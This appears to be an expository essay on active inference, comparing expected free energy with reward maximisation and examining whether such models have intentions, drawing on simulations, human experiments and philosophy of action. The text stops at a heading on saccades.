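Empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits, if three actions lead with certainty to three different observations, and zero if they all lead to the same observation.

Wilson and colleagues calculated it for a simplified version of the T-maze, with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. The agent has two moves and three possible actions (Left, Right and Cue). Once it enters an arm, it keeps getting the same observation whatever it does next. It can plan only one step ahead, so it visits the cue purely for the one bit of information it gets from it.

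| Situation | What the agent expects from its actions | Empowerment | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an arm | The same observation from all three | 0 bits | Zero |
| At the start | Cheese or a shock from Left and from Right, with even odds; a signal from Cue | 1 bit | Intermediate |
| After the cue | A different observation from each, with certainty | 1.585 bits | High |

At the start, Left and Right count as one action because the agent expects the same results from both. After it sees the cue, it expects different results, so they count as two. Wilson and colleagues conclude that an agent does not need empowerment as an extra aim, because reducing its uncertainty already increases its control. This is true of the first move. On the second, the agent goes to the cheese and its empowerment drops from 1.585 bits to zero, so by this measure it has no agency left once it has reached its goal.

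The figures in the table are for *potential* empowerment, which assumes that the agent is free to choose any action and so ignores what it wants. Wilson and colleagues also consider *actual* empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. They note that this would always be zero for an agent that likes cheese, since it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese. Actual empowerment therefore gives the lowest possible score to an agent that reliably pursues its goal.

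A thermostat has a potential empowerment of 1 bit if its heater reliably determines whether the next reading is warm or cold. The agent at the start of the maze also has 1 bit, while the agent in the cold room has only about 0.82 bits because its actions have less certain results. Empowerment measures how much control a position offers, so even a simple device can have high empowerment.

The score also depends on how the modeller describes the observations. In the T-maze that comes with pymdp, a software package for active inference, each observation also records where the agent is. There are 24 possible combinations, and every action leads to different ones, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. Wilson and colleagues built the smaller maze partly for this reason. They suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about, which would make the measure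 depend partly on C. This change would not raise the score of the agent in the cold room above the thermostat's, because that agent observes only warmth and cold.

They propose using these grades to govern AI systems. Systems with zero agency would need physical constraints, intermediate ones would respond to direct controls and to changes in their preferences, and those with high agency would need social norms or other influences that work through their own models. Because the grade of the agent in the maze changes as it moves, it would need all three kinds of governance within two moves.

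## Whether the account differs from maximising reward

Much of the behaviour described so far resembles that of agents built by *reinforcement learning*, in which the designer assigns a number, the reward, to each state of the world and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. To make a robot seek warm rooms, the designer would reward warmth. It isn't obvious that the designer of the agent in the cold room did anything different by typing 0.9 into C. If a prior preference is only a reward on a logarithmic scale, active inference has renamed goals without explaining them.

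### Turning rewards into preferences

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* gives the translation. If $R(s)$ is the reward for state $s$, the matching preference is

$$C_\beta(s)=\frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\beta R(s')}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln C_\beta(s)=\beta R(s)+\text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every state, so it never affects a choice. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. If warmth has a reward of 1 and cold has a reward of 0, a $\beta$ of 2.2 gives warmth a preferred probability of 0.9, and a $\beta$ of 4.6 gives it 0.99. The translation also works in reverse, because the logarithm of a preferred probability can be treated as a reward. Writing a goal as a probability distribution therefore adds nothing by itself.

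The scale of the preference, $\beta$, can change what an active inference agent chooses, because it sets how much a unit of reward counts against a nat of information. Doubling all the rewards of an agent that only maximises reward would not change how it acts. In the cold room, the active inference agent switches from the weak heater to the strong one when $\beta$ rises past about 2.3, whereas a reward maximiser picks the strong one at any scale.

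Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, take the same translation further. They propose that value is log-evidence, the log probability of an observation under the agent's model. This is surprise with the sign reversed, so the meow, with a surprise of 0.69, has a value of −0.69. They think this avoids a circularity they see in reward-based accounts, where behaviour maximises value but value is defined as whatever optimal behaviour maximises.

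Friston and colleagues' own account may be circular in the same way, because one could infer an agent's prior beliefs from its behaviour and then use them to explain that behaviour. They answer that higher levels of the system shape the priors at lower levels, and that natural selection may shape the priors at the top by keeping the better models. But someone who explains behaviour by rewards can equally say that natural selection shaped what animals find rewarding. Friston and colleagues also say that they want to accommodate optimal control theory, not offer an alternative to it. They show that prior beliefs can specify any optimal policy, which makes the framework general but also means that no optimal policy could count as evidence against it.

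In *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control*, Moreno-Bote (2026) questions the use of free energy, arguing that an agent keeps its condition stable more successfully if it directly maximises the probability of its desired observations, and not just the bound that free energy provides. Such an agent would still have desired observations, but it would pursue them much as an ordinary maximiser does.

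### When the two theories agree

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that the policy with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward under three conditions. The agent must know how its actions change the world, its inferences must be exact, and $\beta$ must grow without limit, so that the agent prefers only the most rewarding states. If several policies earn the same reward, the agent chooses the one that leaves its future states most open and its observations most informative.

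Scoring fixed sequences of actions doesn't reduce reward over a single step, but it can in a longer task. Suppose the agent can turn right, towards a prize that it will get 60% of the time, or left, into a hall where one of two doors to the same prize will open at random. Turning left and walking through the open door always works. But the standard scheme scores "left, then the first door" and "left, then the second door" separately, and each works only half the time, so the agent turns right. A recursive scheme called *sophisticated inference* works out the best last step for every situation the agent might then be in, and uses the result to choose the step before. With this scheme, the agent turns left and takes whichever door is open. In the limit of large $\beta$, sophisticated inference coincides with backward induction, a standard method in control theory, and so it maximises reward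 over any finite number of steps.

Reward maximisation is therefore a limiting case of active inference. The theorem doesn't show that the two agree at ordinary strengths of preference. In the limit, information matters only for breaking ties, so most of what is distinctive about active inference is lost.

Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, claim in the other direction that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. Their main assumption is that the agent responds deterministically to its environment, which they defend by saying that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics. They then derive that the expected free energy of a course of action equals the negative log probability that the agent will take it.

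This result relies on a very thin notion of preference. In the derivation, the agent's preferences are the probabilities of what will happen given its history, before its next action is specified. If a smoker who wants to quit will fill the room with smoke on 95% of evenings, the derivation gives a smoky room a preferred probability of 0.95, so this notion of preference fails the test of divergence. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* also sets aside the agent's own representations, so its universality claim concerns how one can redescribe behaviour. A useful comparison with reward needs a C fixed without first looking at what the agent does.

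### Seeking information without a bonus

Designers of reinforcement learning agents often add a bonus for exploring, because an agent that only pursues the rewards it knows about may never find better ones. Da Costa and colleagues count it as an advantage that expected free energy makes such bonuses unnecessary. Expected free energy already includes an information term, whose weight relative to the log preference is always one, although the work of Millidge and colleagues showed that it is disputed whether this term follows from a deeper principle.

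A reward maximiser can also seek information without a bonus for doing so, if it plans using its beliefs. In the standard method, described by Friston, Adams and Montague, the designer treats the agent's belief about the hidden state as the state itself and replaces the reward with its average under that belief. In the T-maze, an agent that maximises this expected reward will therefore visit the cue, and will stop visiting it once it knows where the reward is. The simulated rat's visits to the cue are a reason to say that it has a goal and beliefs, but not to prefer expected free energy to reward.

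Simulations have the same limitation when they compare curious agents with weak baselines. In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, an agent that sought information about the current state checked a cue on every trial and earned more than an agent that explored at random. But an agent that planned only for reward, treating its beliefs as states, could also check the cue whenever it improved the later choice.

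Active inference can even use the same method of calculation as reward maximisation. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, write expected free energy as a Bellman equation, the kind of equation reinforcement learning uses to add up future reward. Their version discounts the future and runs over belief states, so the agent can work out its whole strategy in advance. It still adds up expected free energy rather than reward.

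That difference matters when the agent cannot use the information. The agent that could read a clear thermometer or a fogged one had no later decision to make, but it still favoured the clear one. No reward based on the room's temperature would produce this preference. The difference also appears in agents that plan only one step ahead, since Wilson and colleagues' one-step planner still went to the cue, whereas a reward maximiser with the same horizon would have expected no gain from going there.

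A designer can close this gap with a bonus. Let $\bar R$ be a policy's average reward and $I$ its epistemic value. For a single step, the two kinds of agent choose policies with probabilities proportional to

$$\underbrace{e^{\gamma(\beta\bar R+I)}}_{\text{active inference}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{e^{\kappa(\bar R+wI)}}_{\text{reward with a bonus}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how consistently the second agent follows its scores and $w$ is the size of its bonus. If $\kappa=\gamma\beta$ and $w=1/\beta$, the probabilities are identical. An experimenter who fits all these numbers to one set of choices can't tell the two apart.

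Active inference makes a stronger prediction if $\beta$ has to stay the same from one task to the next. Someone who would give up one apple for one bit of useless information should give up two apples for two bits. They should also give up an apple for a lottery with one more bit of entropy, if its average prize is otherwise the same, because in this theory watching an uncertain lottery play out counts as gaining information. In a theory with a bonus, the number of apples given up per bit could differ in each case. Experiments that measure how much reward people give up for uncertainty are therefore more useful than ones that only show that people explore.

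### Tests on people

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) used snacks to test the prediction of *The anatomy of choice* about equally good outcomes. They asked 20 students not to eat for at least three and a half hours, had them rate 18 snacks, and kept the six in the middle of each student's ranking. Each student then made 300 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four snacks, all equally likely. At the end, the student got a snack from one of the lotteries they had chosen. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar average ratings but different numbers of snacks.

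Suppose someone likes four snacks equally and must choose between a lottery over all four and a lottery with only one. Both have the same expected utility, so a utility maximiser picks each half the time. Minimising risk adds the entropy of the outcome to the expected utility, and for the four-snack lottery this entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With $\gamma=1$, the agent therefore picks the four-snack lottery 80% of the time.

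In trials where the fitted models clearly disagreed, students made the choice that the entropy model favoured 75% of the time. The results for individual students were more mixed:

| Measure | For entropy | Against entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect of entropy on choice | 16 students | 4 students |
| Statistically significant effects only | 14 | 3 |
| Better-fitting model, with precision fitted to each student | 15 | 5 |
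| Better-fitting model, with the same precision for everyone | 12 | 8 |

When all students shared one precision, the two models' total scores were almost equal, with the utility model slightly ahead. When precision was fitted to each student, the entropy model led by 276 points, but one student accounted for 182 of them. Schwartenbeck and colleagues used a statistical method that limits the influence of such outliers, and it still favoured the entropy model. The three students who significantly avoided entropy are harder to explain, because the theory doesn't allow entropy to have a negative weight.

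The experiment therefore shows that most of these students preferred lotteries with more snacks in them, but not why. They may have enjoyed variety, or the larger set of pictures may have drawn their attention. In a control experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw one colour from the set as a square on the screen. They also tended to choose larger sets, so appetite can't explain the preference, but having more to look at still could. Schwartenbeck and colleagues call the preference "keeping options open", which is also an odd description of a lottery, because chance picks the snack and the student has no further choice to make.

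Schwartenbeck and colleagues grant that a utility theory could include a preference for entropy, but reply that their theory requires this preference, whereas a utility theorist would be adding it to fit the data. This requirement is a fair advantage for their theory in the 16 cases and a problem in the other four. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* cites the experiment as evidence for minimising surprise, but describes that principle as an extension of utility maximisation.

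*An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021), by Marković and colleagues, tests how well agents perform, not how people choose. (A multi-armed bandit is a set of slot machines whose payouts the player has to discover.) *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* cites it as evidence that active inference markedly outperforms reinforcement learning in environments that keep changing. That is a good reason for engineers to try active inference where information quickly goes out of date, but people might handle the same problem differently.

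In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG) while 25 people played a similar game for 120 trials. A safe path always yielded six apples. A risky path yielded between zero and twelve, and its state, good or bad, changed at random on every trial. On some trials, players could give a ranger one apple to learn the state before they chose a path. Players earned more money if they collected more apples.

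Zhang and colleagues fitted an active inference model and two reinforcement learning models to each person's choices. Active inference fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and they say that it captured people's inclination to explore particularly well, since players usually asked the ranger. But asking also pays. The payout probabilities give the risky path an average of 9.6 apples in the good state and 2.4 in the bad one:

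| Strategy | Average apples per trial |
|---|---|
| Always take the safe path | 6.0 |
| Always take the risky path | 6.0 |
| Ask, then take the better path | 6.8 |

Someone who had learned these averages and cared only about apples would ask every time. The information is worth 1.8 apples, so requiring two apples per question would have been more revealing. A reward maximiser would then stop asking, while someone who valued the information for its own sake might continue.

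The comparison also used a more flexible version of active inference than the theory specifies. Zhang and colleagues fitted separate weights for learning the state, for learning the payouts and for the reward, although expected free energy gives all three a weight of one. The parameters they list for the reinforcement learning models include no bonus for information, though some models have one. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, for example, describes models that track each option's average reward and the uncertainty about that average, and use the uncertainty to guide exploration. Outperforming a model without such a bonus is evidence that people are curious, but it doesn't show that expected free energy is the right account of their curiosity.

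The brain recordings have a similar limitation. Expected free energy correlated with activity in the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, while people decided whether to ask, and with activity in the middle frontal gyrus while they chose a path. Both correlations were stronger than those for reward alone. At the first choice, the correlation with reward also appeared earlier, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the brain values the reward first and adds the information afterwards. But any theory that adds a value for information to a value for reward would predict much the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that only some of the correlations survived correction for multiple comparisons.

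They also cite the *complete class theorem*, which they take to mean that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some set of prior beliefs makes the behaviour optimal. They present this as a strength of Bayesian models. It also means that a good fit is weak evidence for a model unless something other than the fitted choices constrains its priors.

### What the modeller puts in

In simulations the modeller chooses the priors, which raises the question of how much of the behaviour comes from that choice. Torresan and colleagues gave agents in a small grid hard or soft goals, with or without intermediate goals. They think that specifying a preference amounts to designing a reward function. A hard goal resembles a reward that arrives only at the end, a soft goal resembles one that grows as the agent gets closer, and intermediate goals act as reward shaping.

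One of their results shows where the resemblance stops. Around the fiftieth episode, the agents without intermediate goals suddenly got worse at reaching the far corner, before recovering. By then they had come to rate some failing routes above successful ones, because they had rarely tried the failing routes and didn't know where they led. Suppose C gives the target square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01, and the agent adds up its scores over four moves:

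| Route | Total log preference (higher is better) | Total risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Known to reach the target on the last move | −13.9 | 13.9 |
| Known never to reach it | −18.4 | 18.4 |
| Untried, with every square equally likely at each step | −16.4 | 7.6 |

An agent that used the log preference as its reward would take the route it knows, whereas an agent that minimises risk prefers an untried route. This is because a vague forecast is closer to the preferred distribution than a confident forecast of the wrong square, and even the successful route is on wrong squares for three moves. Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore. It is a real difference from maximising reward, but designers usually wouldn't want it. The agents partly compensated by choosing the move that the most probable routes had in common. Combining intermediate goals with hard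 preferences removed the problem, because C then matched the successful route at every step.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote instead tested an active inference agent with almost no preferences. Their agents lived in a grid of 25 squares. Food came and went at random in two opposite corners, and an agent could tell whether a corner had food only by standing there. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and an agent with no energy died. The active inference agent strongly disfavoured having no energy and preferred all other combinations of place and energy equally.

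Its rival followed the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent has no preferences over outcomes and tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. The rival avoided starving because a dead agent can only stay where it is, which would end the variety in its actions. The goal of staying alive comes partly from the modellers, who decided which actions an agent has and that a dead one has no choice. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite Alex Kiefer's argument that the two theories differ mainly in whether the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit or implicit.

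The active inference agent mostly settled near one source of food. As Mylonas and Moreno-Bote raised its precision from 0.5 to 10, it lived longer but moved around less. The entropy of its visits fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, which is like going from an even spread over 15 squares to an even spread over two. At a precision of 0.8, it lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent and chose its actions about as randomly, but it travelled between the food sources only 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the maximum occupancy agent.

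The active inference agent had no preference for either corner, so its tendency to stay in one must come from elsewhere in the model. Part of it comes from A, the array that links states to observations. Away from a food source, the agent's signal about that source is equally likely to take either of two values, which adds 0.69 nats of ambiguity per step. The total is therefore 0.69 nats when the agent is on one source, because the signal about the other is still random, and 1.39 when it is anywhere else. If the modellers had replaced the random values with a constant "no reading", the signal would have been just as uninformative about the food, but the ambiguity would have been zero everywhere and this reason to stay would have disappeared. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more widely where uncertainty is less concentrated in a few places.

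## Whether the model has intentions

A reward or a preferred outcome can rank courses of action, but a person can rank their options without deciding on one. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless hold that active inference agents act intentionally, because the agents' beliefs and preferences together select a policy. Donald Davidson described intentional action in much the same way in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he later found this description incomplete because it left out intentions for the future. A person can intend to review a book before opening it, when there is not yet any action for beliefs and desires to explain. The harder question is whether active inference models contain anything like this kind of intention.

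### What an intention does

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from the fact that people make plans. They often decide what to do in advance, sometimes between equally attractive options, because a settled plan lets them coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. Suppose someone decides in March to fly to Rome in June. They don't reconsider the decision every morning, they rule out plans that conflict with the trip, and they work out how to get to the airport. An intention therefore settles a choice, persists, constrains later plans and prompts reasoning about how to carry it out.

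A strong desire doesn't do all this. Bratman points out that he can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque summed up the difference in 1990 by defining intention as "choice with commitment". *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tries to make commitment measurable. It counts an agent as committed to a goal if a measure of the agent's intention stays high from some point on, and drops only when the agent believes that it has reached the goal or can't reach it.

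### Intention as a belief about what one will do

On a rival theory, an intention is a kind of belief, or at least involves one. A traveller who has decided on Rome says "I'm going to Rome in June", which could also be a prediction. Paul Grice noticed that "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds odd. Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe it. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya developed versions of this idea. In Velleman's version, an intention is an expectation that motivates its own fulfilment. He first attributed this motivation to a desire to understand oneself, and later to an aim below the level of the person.

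This is the natural theory of intention for active inference. If the aim below the level of the person is to minimise free energy, the theory comes close to the model in *The anatomy of choice*, where the agent forms a belief about what it will do and draws its action from that belief. Combining the two gives the theory a mechanism and provides a reason to call the agent's belief an intention.

They also share a problem that Bratman calls promiscuity. If people tend to do whatever they expect of themselves, someone who expects to trip on a step should feel drawn to trip. Models that score policies can avoid this, because in these models only beliefs about policies produce action. Tripping is something that might happen to the agent on the way upstairs, not a policy it is considering. Accepting this answer means giving up the claim that any firm expectation about oneself can serve as an intention.

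The standard objection is that people can intend things without being confident of success. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Bratman, someone intends to post their bills on the way to work but doesn't believe they will, because they know they are forgetful. One reply is that they intend only to try, but a forgetful person may not even try. Setiya replies that forming an intention makes people more confident than they would otherwise be, even if they remain unsure.

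Active inference can easily adopt Setiya's reply, because Bayesian beliefs come in degrees. It also separates confidence in an action from confidence in its result. For example, the agent in the cold room is 93% sure it will switch on a heater, and it gives the weak heater only an 80% chance of working.

Degrees of belief help with another of Bratman's examples. A player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and aims at a target in each, knowing that the games are linked so that it is impossible to hit both. The player can't consistently believe outright that each shot will hit, but can consistently give each a 30% chance. Bratman concludes that the player does not intend to hit either target, although a hit would be intentional. A defender of the belief theory could say instead that the player partly intends each hit.

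This reply lets the belief theory allow for uncertainty about success, but the theory still has to explain how a person settles on one option. Someone who is 50% sure of going to Rome in June and 50% sure of taking the course has consistent beliefs but hasn't chosen either, so they can't yet book a flight or tell a friend when to expect them.

### A model with intended states

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, add something like intentions to the models. The journal *Neural Computation* published the paper in 2025. It distinguishes three kinds of behaviour:

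| Behaviour | How the system acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | It follows a reflex, a set point or a table of actions, without anticipating consequences | Thermostat |
| Sentient | It scores actions by what it expects to observe as a result | Perhaps insects |
| Intentional | It also aims at a particular hidden state, which may be many steps away | Perhaps mammals |

These are technical definitions, and Friston and colleagues leave open what they imply about consciousness. An agent whose behaviour is "sentient" in this sense chooses policies by their expected free energy, $G$. An "intentional" agent adds a penalty for moves that close off the state it intends to reach. If $K$ is the penalty, its choice rule is

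$$P(\pi)\propto e^{-G(\pi)-K(\pi)},\qquad K(\pi)=\kappa\sum_{s\notin I}q(s\mid\pi)$$

Here $I$ is the set of states that keep the agent on a shortest path to its target, and $\kappa$ is a large number. The agent finds $I$ by *backward induction*, which means working back from the target to the present. A maze of six squares shows how:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

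The agent is on square 4 and intends to reach square 6. Walls separate square 5 from squares 2 and 6, so square 5 is a dead end, although it is next to the target.

1. The agent marks the target, square 6.
2. It marks every square from which one move leads to a marked square. This adds square 3.
3. It repeats this step, which adds square 2, then square 1, then square 4.
4. It stops there, because it is on square 4. It took four rounds to get back to that square, so the target is four moves away.
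5. It goes back one round, to the squares within three moves of the target: 1, 2, 3 and 6. These make up $I$, and it penalises any move that would take it elsewhere.
6. It moves and repeats the procedure until it arrives.

Suppose that $G$ favours square 5 because it is close to the target in a straight line, and that $\kappa$ is 6.9, which makes a penalised move a thousand times less likely relative to the others:

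| Move | $G$ | Probability without the penalty | $K$ | Probability with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to square 1 | 2 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.996 |
| Right to square 5 | 1 | 0.58 | 6.9 | 0.003 |
| Stay on square 4 | 2 | 0.21 | 6.9 | 0.001 |

The method takes little computation because it records only whether each move is possible, meaning that its probability is above a small threshold. The agent can therefore choose a slow route. Suppose a hatch between squares 5 and 6 opens on 2% of attempts, and the threshold is 1%. The agent will count square 5 as one move from the target and go there to try the hatch, which takes 50 attempts on average, when it could walk round in four moves. Friston and colleagues accept that the method suits only agents with precise goals and precise knowledge of how states follow one another. They conclude that a baby could not act intentionally, by definition,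 because it has no precise model of hidden states.

### Pong, a maze and the Tower of Hanoi

Friston and colleagues first simulated the cell cultures that played *Pong*. The agent had 30 sensors and a paddle one square wide in a box of five by six squares. It started with no information about what the sensors meant or whether it could control the paddle. Whenever it missed the ball, all the sensors received random input. The agent learned that misses led to unpredictable observations and began to avoid misses for that reason alone. It missed the ball for the first 150 steps, then managed rallies of up to seven hits within 512 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time.

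In a wider and lower box, eight by four, the agent had to move the paddle earlier, and its rallies never exceeded four hits. The researchers then specified its intended states as those in which the paddle hits the ball. With backward induction, the agent produced rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three minutes. The living cultures never played like this, so Friston and colleagues suggest that the cultures' behaviour was sentient but not intentional.

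In the maze, the agent could sense only whether it was on a white square or a black one, and it preferred white. It explored for 256 steps, visiting every location before returning to any. It was then given a target. With a weak preference for white squares, equivalent to a preferred probability of 73%, it took a short cut across a black one. With a strong preference, equivalent to 98%, it took a route of about 20 steps that avoided black squares.

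The last task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which four coloured balls on three pegs can form 360 arrangements. The agent had 12 moves to turn one arrangement into another. An agent that merely preferred observations resembling the target arrangement solved puzzles that needed up to four moves but none that needed more. An agent that had the target as an intended state solved all 100 puzzles, including some that needed at least eight moves.

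These large differences don't isolate the effect of having an intention. Both agents in the puzzle calculated expected free energy only one move ahead, but backward induction let the second agent look up to 64 moves back from the target. An agent that had no intended states but could search eight moves ahead might solve the same puzzles, though it would need much more computation. In *Pong*, the researchers also told the second agent which states to aim for, information the first agent lacked.

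Friston and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can't explain this behaviour, because the agent never optimises a reward. But a reward maximiser that lost one point for every move before reaching square 6 would also rank the squares by their distance from that square and go up to square 1. The simulations are good evidence that backward induction is an efficient way to plan.

### How far an intended state is an intention

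The intended state has some of the functions that Bratman assigns to intentions. Backward induction finds means to an end, and the penalty excludes attractive moves that would make the end harder to reach. The model also separates intended effects from foreseen ones. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists among Cohen and Levesque's conditions that an agent need not intend all the side effects it expects. The agent that cut across the black square expected to land on it but didn't intend to, and it would have taken the same route if the square had been white.

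The model also handles persistence fairly well. The intended state stays fixed while the agent is on its way. If a new wall cuts off the target and the agent learns about it, every available move gets the same penalty, so the penalties cancel out. The agent then acts on $G$ alone until a way through opens. This resembles the test in *Towards Responsible AI*, which allows a committed agent to stop pursuing a goal it believes it can't reach.

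The constraint on later plans is weaker than Bratman's. For Bratman, a decision does more than add one consideration to weigh against others. In the model, the penalty is a number added to $G$, so the agent will still choose a move with a large enough advantage in $G$. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but the agent would then stick to its route even in an emergency. The penalty also applies only to moves, not to other intentions. A modeller can therefore give the agent two intended states that can't both be reached, and the agent will aim for the nearer one.

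Aiming for the nearer intended state is also a poor substitute for settling on one. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor of seven squares, with an intended state at each end. If it happens to step left, it keeps going that way only because the left end is now nearer. If something then pushes it two squares to the right, it will head for the right end. A person who had decided to meet a friend at the left end would turn round and walk back.

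Junker and colleagues doubt that intended states are intentions. They argue that if an intention is only a prior belief about which hidden state the agent will bring about, it may not differ enough from a belief or a desire to play its special part in planning. The agents in *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) strengthen this doubt. Their goal is also a preferred hidden state, a square on a grid, but they score policies only by expected free energy. A preference about hidden states therefore can't be what makes behaviour intentional. The backward induction would have to make the difference, but it is a way of reasoning about means and could serve a desire just as well.

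Junker and colleagues also consider identifying an intention with the policy the agent selects. But the agent selects a policy because of what it believes and prefers, so the intention would reduce to a belief and a desire. This need not be a defect, since Sinhababu (2013) defends that reduction against Bratman and Setiya in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. If Sinhababu is right, models that score policies already have intentions, but on Bratman's view they still need a state that keeps a choice in place after the agent has made it.

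### Tied options

The need for such a state is clearest when two options are equally good. Philosophers call these *Buridan cases*, after the donkey that starves between two identical bales of hay. Junker and colleagues raise them against the version of the theory in which agents have only precise predictions, because such an agent has no reason to favour one of two equally precise predictions. They argue that a defender who says some hidden prior or random noise always tips the balance is denying that the options were ever tied.

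Models that score policies can easily pick between equally good options. The softmax gives two equally good policies a probability of one half each, and the agent draws one at random. The randomness affects only the draw, so the agent can act even though the options remain equally good. In *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, a grid had six equally good routes to the goal. The agents that discovered all six gave them roughly equal probabilities and picked among them at random from one episode to the next.

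The agent has difficulty sticking to its choice. Suppose Rome and Athens are equally attractive, and the agent draws again every morning until it books a flight. It has only a one in 16 chance of drawing the same city five mornings in a row. A person who has picked Rome can buy a guidebook that afternoon, even though Athens is still just as attractive.

Defenders of active inference can best reply with *deep temporal models*, in which a higher level represents slowly changing circumstances and sets the context for faster decisions below. Junker and colleagues describe how this might work for someone on a diet. A precise high-level policy of dieting gives less weight to the expected taste of cake and more to policies that lead to healthier food. The person can recognise that cake would satisfy one of their preferences and still not eat it.

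The same idea could keep a traveller's choice stable. Suppose the higher level has a state "going to Rome" that has a 99% chance of lasting from one day to the next, and otherwise changes to "going to Athens". With $\gamma=1$, Athens would have to become better by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6 nats, before the agent was equally likely to choose either city. A small discount on flights to Athens would not change the plan, but news that Rome's airports had closed might. Friston and colleagues suggest that a higher level could also supply the intended state for the level below, which would then work out how to reach it, but they leave this to later work.

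A follower of Bratman could object that this is only inertia. A person who drops a plan for no reason has made a mistake, whereas an agent whose state changes by chance on the hundredth day has only changed. But Bratman justifies the demands of consistency and stability largely by their usefulness. A modeller could test the same justification by checking whether agents with slow high-level states coordinate better than agents that choose afresh each day. The proposal would still need a way for the higher level to register which city the agent had drawn.

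### Knowing what one is doing

Many active inference models don't give the agent a record of its own choices. Standard theories of movement include an *efference copy*, a duplicate of the motor command that signals the upcoming movement to the rest of the brain. Active inference usually omits this copy because descending predictions and reflexes produce the movement. An agent built this way has to infer from its observations what it has been doing.

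*Active inference for action-unaware agents* compares such agents with others that remember their actions. An agent that remembers them has to compare only possible futures, since all its policies share one known past. An agent that doesn't remember treats each policy as a complete sequence from start to finish. If the beginning of a sequence doesn't fit what the agent has observed, the sequence loses probability. There were ten agents of each kind, first in a T-maze for 100 episodes and then in a three-by-three grid for 180:

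| | Remember their actions | Infer their actions |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze: all ten succeed fairly consistently from | Episode 33 | Episode 36 |
| Grid: all ten first succeed in | Episode 37 | Episode 38 |
| Sets of beliefs about the past to update | One | One per policy, up to 256 in the grid |

Both kinds of agent got worse in the grid after their first complete success, and those that inferred their actions had the sharpest drops. Overall, the agents that inferred their actions did almost as well as the others but needed much more computation. The inference was easy in both environments because the agents could always tell which square they were on and each move had a fixed result. Once they had learned how moves work, they could usually tell from their position what they had done. The experiment shows that agents can reach a goal without a record of their actions, provided that the results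 make those actions clear.

Acting intentionally may require more than that. Even an agent without a record has a belief, before it moves, about what it will do. This belief comes from scoring its policies and not from watching itself, so it is a reasonable candidate for what Anscombe called practical knowledge. But when options are tied, the belief doesn't identify which one the agent will take. Suppose the agent has to press one of two identical buttons, and only a light that comes on later shows which one it pressed. It gives each button a probability of one half, picks the left one at random and presses it. Until the light comes on, it still gives each button a probability of one half. A person who had picked the left button would know before moving that they meant to press that one.

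Mistakes raise a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent gives the right-hand route a probability of 0.9 and the left-hand route 0.1, and its movements go the wrong way 5% of the time. It sets off to the right, slips and ends up on the left. If it has no record of its choice and the routes' scores haven't changed, Bayes' rule now gives a 68% chance that it was following the left-hand route all along, so it will probably continue on that route. Anscombe's shopper, having picked up the wrong item, puts it back and doesn't conclude that they meant to buy it. An agent that remembered choosing the right-hand route could likewise recognise the slip as a mistake.

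Active inference could give agents this kind of knowledge without giving up its theory of movement. A person who raises an arm knows that they are raising it but not which motor neurons are firing. Similarly, a model could hide the motor signals from the agent but record, at a higher level, which policy it has drawn. The agent could then keep to its choice when policies are tied, and recognise a slip. The modeller has to add this record, because expected free energy only scores the options before the agent chooses.

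## Whether the account explains what is salient

An intention can direct someone's eyes, as when a shopper scans a shelf for the next item on the list, but most eye movements happen without one. According to Zimmermann and Pomè (2026) in *Actions as perceptual experiments*, people make about 100,000 *saccades* (quick jumps of the eyes) a day. Before each jump, something has to make one place a better target than the others. Active inference includes a specific proposal about what makes it better, which researchers have tested on people. The proposal might also explain why some things stand out for an agent while others leave it indifferent.

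### Saccades as experiments

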